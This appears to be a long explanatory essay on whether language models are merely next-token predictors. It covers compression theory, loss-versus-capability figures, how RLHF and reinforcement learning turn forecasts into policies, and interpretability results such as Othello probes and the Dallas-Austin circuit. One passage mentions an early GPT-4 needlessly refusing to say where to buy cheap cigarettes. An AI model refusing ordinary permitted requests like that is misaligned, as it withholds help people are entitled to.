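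*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from this equivalence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team also connected compression with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. After 1, 4, 9, 16, a short program that prints the squares would count for far more than a long one that lists arbitrary numbers, so the method would strongly favor 25 as the next number. No computer can carry it out exactly. But if lowering the loss meant approximating it, a model with low loss would have found something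 like the rule behind its data, and Hinton's conclusion would nearly follow.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this does not follow. They write the expected loss as

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Here P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's. H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match exactly. The formula has no term for programs or their lengths. Two systems that give the same probabilities get the same loss, however they compute them.

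They also tested 26 language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on predicting digits generated by small programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has come up so far. A mixture of programs that gave this code a tenth of its starting weight could never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits behind the code. Every model exceeded that limit. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. In another of their experiments, a conventional statistical method predicted the next bit substantially better than a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, but was no better at recovering the exact mechanism that had produced the data.

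This is good evidence that language models don't carry out Solomonoff induction, at least on streams of digits. It counts less against Hinton's argument, because people don't carry out Solomonoff induction either, and nobody concludes that they fail to understand their own language. Zenil and colleagues also say that a network could learn an algorithm, or even a bounded version of Solomonoff's method, but they argue that you can't tell from the loss alone whether it has.

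A study of planetary orbits gives a concrete case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. It received the successive positions of planets as tokens, learned to predict the next position, and did so very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then asked whether it had found Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force depends on the two masses, the distance between them, and a constant, G. After some further training to output the force on a planet, the network still predicted forces poorly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions were complicated, looked nothing like Newton's law, and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

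So it's possible to predict orbits very well without Newton's law, as Kepler did when he described them as ellipses nearly eighty years before Newton published it. But Kepler did understand something about the planets, so failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that the network has learned no structure.

The result also depends on what the network had to predict. A description of the curve is enough to predict a planet's next position. Text about physics includes exam questions about falling apples, satellites and tides, and a trick that works for one of these often fails for the next. As the text becomes more varied, fewer shortcuts work everywhere and a general rule becomes more useful. This is the best reason to think that training on large amounts of text tends to produce understanding, but researchers still have to look inside language models to check whether they contain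 general rules.

### What lowering the loss guarantees

The loss might determine much of a model's behavior even if it doesn't determine the mechanism. Cao and Vempala prove a theorem to this effect. They define a *distinguisher*, a checker that reads a document up to some point along with the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it could output 1 when those tokens break a rule of grammar. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over all positions in a document. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, can make each word look plausible, but a checker that reads four or more words at a time will easily distinguish its text from real text.

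The theorem concerns networks with the lowest next-token loss possible for their size. It involves a checker, a program that tries to tell a model's text from real text. For any window of k tokens, limit on the checker's size and running time, and tolerance ε, training such networks at two slightly different sizes can produce, with probability at least 0.9, a model whose text no checker within the limit can tell from real text with an advantage above ε.

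The proof shows that any successful checker, whatever it looks for, can be used to build a better model. If a checker catches the model with advantage α over a window of k tokens, making the model less likely to write whatever the checker flags would lower its average loss by at least α²/4k per token. The improved model consists of the old model plus the checker, so it is only somewhat larger. If the lowest-loss network of that larger size beats the original by less than α²/4k per token, then no such checker can exist. For a window of 20 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, that threshold is 0.000125 per token.

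Predicting text well can require a model to behave in a certain way, though this doesn't establish that it understands the text. If the training text consists of correct derivations, and a small network can check them, then a model with low enough loss must write derivations that nearly always pass the check, up to the length of its context window. Next-token training therefore teaches more than which word tends to follow which.

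The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a working memory forward, whereas today's chatbots mostly use transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The size of the network grows only moderately with the window, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

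The averaging also matters for Sutskever's detective novel example. A checker that looks only for the wrong culprit in the final scene can detect the error only in windows that contain the name. With 20-token windows in a novel of 100,000 tokens, its advantage is at most 0.0002, so a model could meet any ordinary tolerance and still name the wrong culprit every time.

### Loss and ability in OpenAI's figures

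Hinton's "really good" was vague in 2023, but in November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its base models predict text. It reported their log-perplexity, which is another name for average cross-entropy loss. Pachocki proposed it as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

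That seems a small change compared with the difference in what the models can do. This may be partly because most tokens are easy, so later gains have to come from the hard ones, where Hinton's argument is strongest. But the figures don't show which tokens improved, and the test text was OpenAI's own code rather than detective novels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

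From 2023 to late 2025, language models' abilities rose without a matching improvement in prediction, which suggests that better prediction was not what produced the gains. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but had nearly the same loss (a measure of prediction error). He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and to the shift to models that reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

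In 2026 the opposite happened, as pretraining loss began falling faster but broad indices of capability showed no such break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. One model might predict each token better than another but benefit less from a long chain of reasoning.

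The break in the trend may have a mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The measurement could also be inaccurate. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

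The loss is still informative. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says that the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. That supports the view that better prediction tends to produce ability, even though the link is loose. It doesn't settle whether the ability amounts to understanding.

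Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how closely capability tracks text prediction in open-weight models. Among reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A large part of the progress in open-weight models therefore came from something other than better prediction of existing text. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

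## Is a model still a predictor after post-training?

A base model's probabilities can be right or wrong about something outside the model. If it gives "soon" a probability of 0.75 after "see you", anyone with the training text can count how often "soon" comes next. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made such counts for Pythia, a family of open base models whose training text is public. The model's probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly on a fifth of a sample that Izzo balanced by length and frequency. They differed on the rest, sometimes by a lot, though some of the mismatch may be noise in the counts. The frequencies are still the target of pretraining, because a network that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing them. Post-training changes that target, and how much depends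 on the method.

### Example answers

In instruction tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. Only the text changes, so the tuned model is still a predictor in the full sense. It now predicts what the people who wrote the examples would answer.

Post-training can change a model's behavior a great deal. In her column for The Argument, Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2 the prompt "who was the president in 1880 answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated the instruction as text to continue, and rambled about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the old question among the old documents. Claude responded to the same prompt with a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, then criticized its own meter when Piper asked it to. Piper points out that the training text probably contains few or no examples of one person making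 this request and another fulfilling it.

The comparison overstates what post-training does, because GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, as Piper admits. Comparing one model before and after post-training is fairer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that base GPT-4 did as well on average as the post-trained version on multiple-choice exam questions, and attributed the model's exam abilities mainly to pretraining. For other benchmarks, OpenAI put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt, so that another solved example was a likely continuation. Piper writes that almost all the intelligent behavior we see in AI comes from the later stages. That was wrong about GPT-4's exam results but is more plausible for the reasoning models that followed, which were much more capable at nearly the same prediction loss.

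### Human preferences

A second method uses people's judgments rather than example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared the models' outputs. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its training on human data.

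The reward model is a predictor, since it forecasts people's judgments of text. The language model produces text that people judge favorably, rather than forecasting their judgments. Those judgments are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

The judge can also be a program. For GPT-4, OpenAI used other copies of GPT-4 as graders. Each grader used a written rubric to classify an answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style or a rambling refusal. The developers could then reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalize needless refusals. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version warned against smoking and then suggested tobacco shops and duty-free stores.

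### Answers a computer can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can use a program instead of a judge of style to score a model's answers, and nobody has to write out a solution. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

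Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, call this procedure guess-and-check. The model writes guesses, the program scores them, and the model trains on them with a next-token loss that weights each guess by its reward. The training formula still looks like next-token prediction, but the text now comes from the model itself, so there is no outside author to predict.

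Their main experiment shows that a model can predict its training data well and still give bad answers. They trained small transformers to work out whether a string of 50 bits has an even or odd number of ones. In a quarter of the training examples, the answer included a running result after every bit. The rest gave only the final result, which is very hard for a network to learn to produce in one step. The transformers learned to reproduce this mixture, so a quarter of their sampled answers showed the working and were correct, while the rest were right about half the time. When the software always chose the most likely token, the transformers skipped the working and were right only about half the time, even after about ten million training examples.

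The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, and accuracy soon rose to 100%. Even if training just imitates the correct outputs, the share that show the working grows each round. Of 100 outputs, 25 show the working and are all correct, and about 37 of the 75 guesses are correct by luck, so 40% of the correct outputs show the working. The odds that a correct output shows the working double each round, which raises the share to 57% after the next round and 73% after the one after that.

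Before reinforcement learning, the model showed its working a quarter of the time, which exactly matched the training text. Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers but made it a worse predictor of that text.

### Reward minus divergence

The prediction loss is an average over text that already exists, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, an average over text the model writes. If reward were all that counted, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tied. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

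A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = expected reward − β × D(new‖base)

D is the same divergence as in the formula for the loss, this time between the new model's probabilities and the base model's. To compute it, take the logarithm of new probability over base probability for each possible text, and average over the texts that the new model writes. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

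new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.718 and 0.1 × 7.389. Dividing each by their total, 2.154, gives the column in the table. The model should stop at this mixture, which scores 0.77 on the objective. The unchanged base model scores only 0.5, with an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A model that always gave answer C would score −0.30, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30.

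*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) give the proof. The objective can be rearranged to β log Z − β × D(new‖optimum), where "optimum" is the distribution in the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the model. The second is largest when the divergence D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the differences between the rewards that would have produced a model's probabilities from the base model's. In the example with β = 1, the logarithms of the ratio of new to base probability are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are one apart, like the rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to avoid needing a separate reward model. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs that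 people have compared.

Real training may stop well short of this optimum or use a different objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their training runs. Without the penalty (β = 0), the optimum in the example would be answer C every time.

### What the new numbers are about

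The base model's probability of 0.1 for answer C was an estimate that about one in ten passages that begin like this continue with C. C's new probability of 0.34 is 0.1 multiplied by e² and divided by 2.154. Nobody could confirm it by counting, because no body of text exists in which C follows 34% of the time. If the developers halve β, the figure becomes 0.66, although nothing the model might have been forecasting has changed.

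There is a serious case for still calling it a prediction. Korbak and colleagues show that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) acts as the evidence, and the result is the base model's forecast updated on the assumption that the text is good. This reading fits some rewards well. If developers only rule out texts with curse words and keep the remaining texts in their original proportions, the new model forecasts curse-free text, and one could check its forecasts against the curse-free part of the original corpus. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the model would likewise approach a forecast of correct text as β shrank toward zero, provided that training kept the correct answers in their original proportions to one another.

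In practice, training doesn't keep them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the correct solutions a model already favors come up more often in its attempts, so they collect more reward and crowd out other correct solutions. With graded rewards, such as helpfulness scores, the "evidence" is a number the developers chose. Korbak and colleagues themselves describe the target as a distribution "specifying the desired behaviour" of the model, which is a good thing to train toward but not a forecast.

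The technical term for a post-trained model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The game of Go shows how a policy can differ from a predictor. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games and then by playing against itself. Lin recalls its famous Move 37, which a professional player seemed extremely unlikely to make. The move was excellent, even though it was a bad forecast of what a professional would do.

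### Calibration before and after

If a post-trained model's probabilities are no longer forecasts, they should be less well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that base GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and that post-training hurt its calibration significantly.

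Rewarding right answers can make a model more certain than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 60% of a batch of questions and its second answer on the other 40%, with nothing to distinguish the two groups. Under the prediction loss, giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 produces an average loss of 0.67, while giving them 0.99 and 0.01 produces 1.85. If each right answer gets one point instead, a model that answers in 60:40 proportions averages 0.52 points per question, and one that always gives its top answer averages 0.60. Reward therefore pushes the top answer's probability toward 1.

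Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration on whole answers rather than single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones. Many post-trained models weren't, and they were typically overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions, which both learned by predicting text, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO.

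Calibration is an imperfect sign of whether a model is still a predictor, though. Base models, which have had no post-training, also became miscalibrated when Nakkiran and colleagues had them reason step by step through math problems. On grade-school problems, the models were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

### "Fine-tuning shifts the distribution"

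The reader of The Argument who told Piper that models are next-token predictors at every stage also claimed that a model has nearly all its information before post-training begins. The optimum formula is good evidence for this view. It multiplies each base probability by a factor to get the new probability, so a text with a base probability of zero would still have a probability of zero whatever the reward.

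The base model also makes reinforcement learning feasible. A random generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Wang (2026) makes this point mathematically in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. If a pretrained model serves as the reference for post-training, it narrows the effective choice at each step from the whole vocabulary to the plausible tokens. A term in the bound on lost reward then falls from the logarithm of the vocabulary size to the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens. With 20 plausible tokens out of 50,000, the term falls from 10.8 to 3.0.

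But "shifts" can cover almost any change. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every base model gives some probability to every text within its length limit, including proofs that nobody has found yet. With a reward of 1 for success and β at 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. At the optimum, a solution that the base model writes once in a billion attempts would then turn up in about one attempt in three. So we can't conclude from the formula alone that reinforcement learning adds nothing of practical importance. We would have to compare what the two models manage in a realistic number of tries.

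Lin points out that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the shift is not a thin layer on top of an unchanged predictor. Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes partly from the weights and partly from separate filters on the official app's servers. Outside groups have retrained the public weights to answer suppressed questions while keeping the model's reasoning ability, so this part of the shift was at least partly reversible.

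### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. They counted a problem as solved at k tries if at least one of k sampled answers passed the check. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at 128 tries than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

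An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its expected score is 2% with one try and 92% with 128, because 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model's expected score is 45% with one try, but only 50% with 128.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 grade-school problems they examined, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. In a second check, which used only two problems, the base model assigned the reinforced model's answers probabilities similar to those of its own likelier answers. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't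 add new reasoning.

One of their findings complicates both sides of the argument under Piper's column. Distillation, which trains a small model to predict text written by a stronger one, raised performance above the base model's at every number of tries. In this comparison, ordinary next-token prediction, unlike reinforcement learning, added abilities. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its own reasoning skill through reinforcement learning.

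*What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering account, reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Given 64 tries per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team canceled a longer training run as a result, but cautions that the finding applies only to its own training recipe.

Chen and colleagues argue that the usual test hides real gains. In standard training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already makes at least one success in 256 tries almost certain. Further training on that problem can't improve the score at 256 tries, but it can still narrow the model's range of solutions. In their run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, the one-try score rose only from 37.3% to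 37.7%, while the score at 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The score at 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is surprising because there were no correct attempts to imitate, but training can still make the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the more common view, that problems without a single success offer the model nothing to reinforce.

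It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's "new" strategy was already somewhere in its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a symbolic task with rules for replacing one string with another, such as "dff" with "b". They trained a transformer only on single-rule steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have taken more than 256 tokens.

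The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 tries and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve the hard ones within 16 tries. It had begun to use valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". None of these shortcuts appeared as steps in its training data. They became common only after thousands of training rounds, and the model then reused them across problems.

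The researchers also trained a version using plain next-token prediction on the successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled. Attempts that reach the right answer sometimes contain invalid steps, and this version learned to copy those too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that are more common in failures become rarer.

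This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something that pretraining did not, though a skeptic could reply that the base model could already do each step and lacked only the room to write them down. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning needs existing skills to build on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to longer lists of numbers and to arrangements of operations not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five subproblems only if they had first seen examples that chained two. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains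 on separate math skills but near-zero accuracy on most problems requiring a new kind of strategy. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that a longer training recipe called ProRL kept extending what a model could solve on some hard coding tasks but leveled off on others.

Most of the information in a post-trained model probably comes from the base model, at least for small open models and standard training recipes. That doesn't mean the model is still a predictor. Even if reinforcement learning only made rare solutions common, the new probabilities would depend on what works rather than on what people tend to write.

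### When tokens are actions

The word "prediction" fits worst when a model's output makes something happen. A model working as an agent might write a command to run a program's tests. Other software runs the tests and adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its next command. Piper describes Claude Code fixing a modification she was making to a video game. When she typed that the game had crashed and that a screenshot was on her desktop, Claude found the most recent screenshot, read the error message and repaired the code, and the game then worked.

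Each call to the model still produces a distribution over next tokens. But suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the command that runs the tests. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, 0.7 is how often the agent will run the tests itself, not an estimate of whether somebody will run them. A pure text predictor could go on to make up plausible test results, since in a document the results come next, but an agent has to stop and let the tests run.

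Lin observes that a loop of this kind can implement a policy over actions without any change to the predictor. His example is GeneGPT, which gave an existing code model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So some of what an agent can do isn't in the model's weights.

Developers can also reward a model for the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends this over training single skills. It found that practice on combined tasks carried over to the individual skills, but that practicing those skills separately might not be enough for combined tasks. The hard part for an agent is often arranging its tool calls so that the output of one determines what it does next. A reward at the end of such a sequence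 can depend on a database or a test suite, and no existing document records the "correct" next token.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Some language models don't predict the next token even in the literal sense. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In LLaDA, an open model from 2025, each round produces a probability distribution for every blank at once. The software keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest and repeats, so it might settle the last word of a sentence before the first.

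A diffusion language model still learns by prediction. In training, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and lower the model's cross-entropy loss on the hidden ones. Wang treats this and next-token prediction as two versions of one problem, which differ only in whether the model sees the words on both sides of the gap or just those before it. After pretraining, a diffusion model therefore forecasts text, though it isn't a next-token predictor. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning does output next-token probabilities, but they are no longer forecasts. The reward formula assigns probabilities to whole texts, regardless of the order in which a model fills them in, so training on reward can also turn a diffusion model's forecasts into a policy.

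## What does a model compute on the way to a token?

Nobody can tell just by reading a language model's code and weights whether a particular set of calculations is adding 36 to 59, working out which state Dallas is in, or recalling a sentence from training. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out.

For each token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first the list contains little more than which token it is. Each layer then revises the list in turn. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens, and layers of neurons, units that each output a single number, transform the information already in the list. The model computes the token scores from the list after the last layer. If a model does any work between reading "Dallas" and outputting "Austin", researchers should be able to find traces of it in these layers.

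### Reading a state and changing it

Probing is one way to study what a model computes. Researchers record the model's internal activity on many texts, label each text with a fact about it, such as its language, and train a small program to predict the label from the activity. If the program works on new texts, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, you could estimate how far a car has driven from the fuel left in its tank, but the car doesn't measure distance that way.

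Probing can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to track human emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance results. Probing has likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network scrambles its input but needn't erase it, so a probe may learn to unscramble it.

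A causal intervention is a harder test. Researchers change the activity they think represents something, leave the rest alone, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, they could read "soccer" from its internal activity. That activity might have reflected the choice without affecting the answer, so they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, and Claude answered "rugby".

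The researchers found these patterns with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes in full. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average across a thousand prompts. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers could read "Spanish" from the model about equally often in all of these tasks, but the model used that pattern in only some of them.

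Interventions can mislead too. Meloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that have "explained" random networks, and a large enough intervention will change almost any model's output. The convincing results are those in which researchers correctly predict the specific new answer an intervention will produce.

### The Othello network

The classic example is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only to predict the next move in millions of lists of randomly chosen legal moves. Each token named a square, and the data contained no board, rules or colors. The network's top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000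 times.

Memorized games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. The network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes trained on a network with random weights. They also altered the internal activity so that one disc changed color, and the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network couldn't have been matching the position to one from its training.

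Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that the board was easier to read than it had seemed, because the network marks each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This suits a network that predicts both players' moves, since the same rules then work for both.

The Othello network is a counterexample to one step in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the inference that a system trained only on form has no model of the world. But the network was tiny and was trained on a single game with perfectly consistent rules, whereas text about everything is much messier.

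### Dallas, Texas, Austin

By 2025 researchers could run similar tests on a commercial chatbot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

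Individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers and traced the computation through that. The substitute is made of 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or being about to name a capital. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced, calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, which gives a wiring diagram for a single prompt. The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, so the diagram also contains "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret.

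In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activated features for Texas, and the "capital" features activated a group of features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group promoted "Austin".

The diagram describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, identified the features that represented California, and used them to replace the Texas features in the original run. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the model had only been recalling a memorized sentence about Dallas, there would have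 been no separate representation of the state to replace.

The model also seems to have the memorized route, since direct connections run from the Dallas features to "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. The claim that the model merely associates Dallas with Austin therefore describes only part of the computation.

The Texas step is probably not an artifact of Anthropic's substitute model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the step from city to state to small sets of ordinary neurons, and could change the model's output by steering those neurons.

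*Verbalizable Representations* tested 50 questions that each had an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the layers before the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer to 6. Across the 50 questions, swapping the middle step for a random alternative of the same kind made the matching answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other swaps may have failed because the model took another route to the answer or because the lens picked out the wrong pattern.

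The researchers tested whether the "ant" pattern simply contains a bit of "6" by swapping the middle step or the final answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. According to Anthropic, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of this work on an open-weight model.

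### Adding 36 and 59

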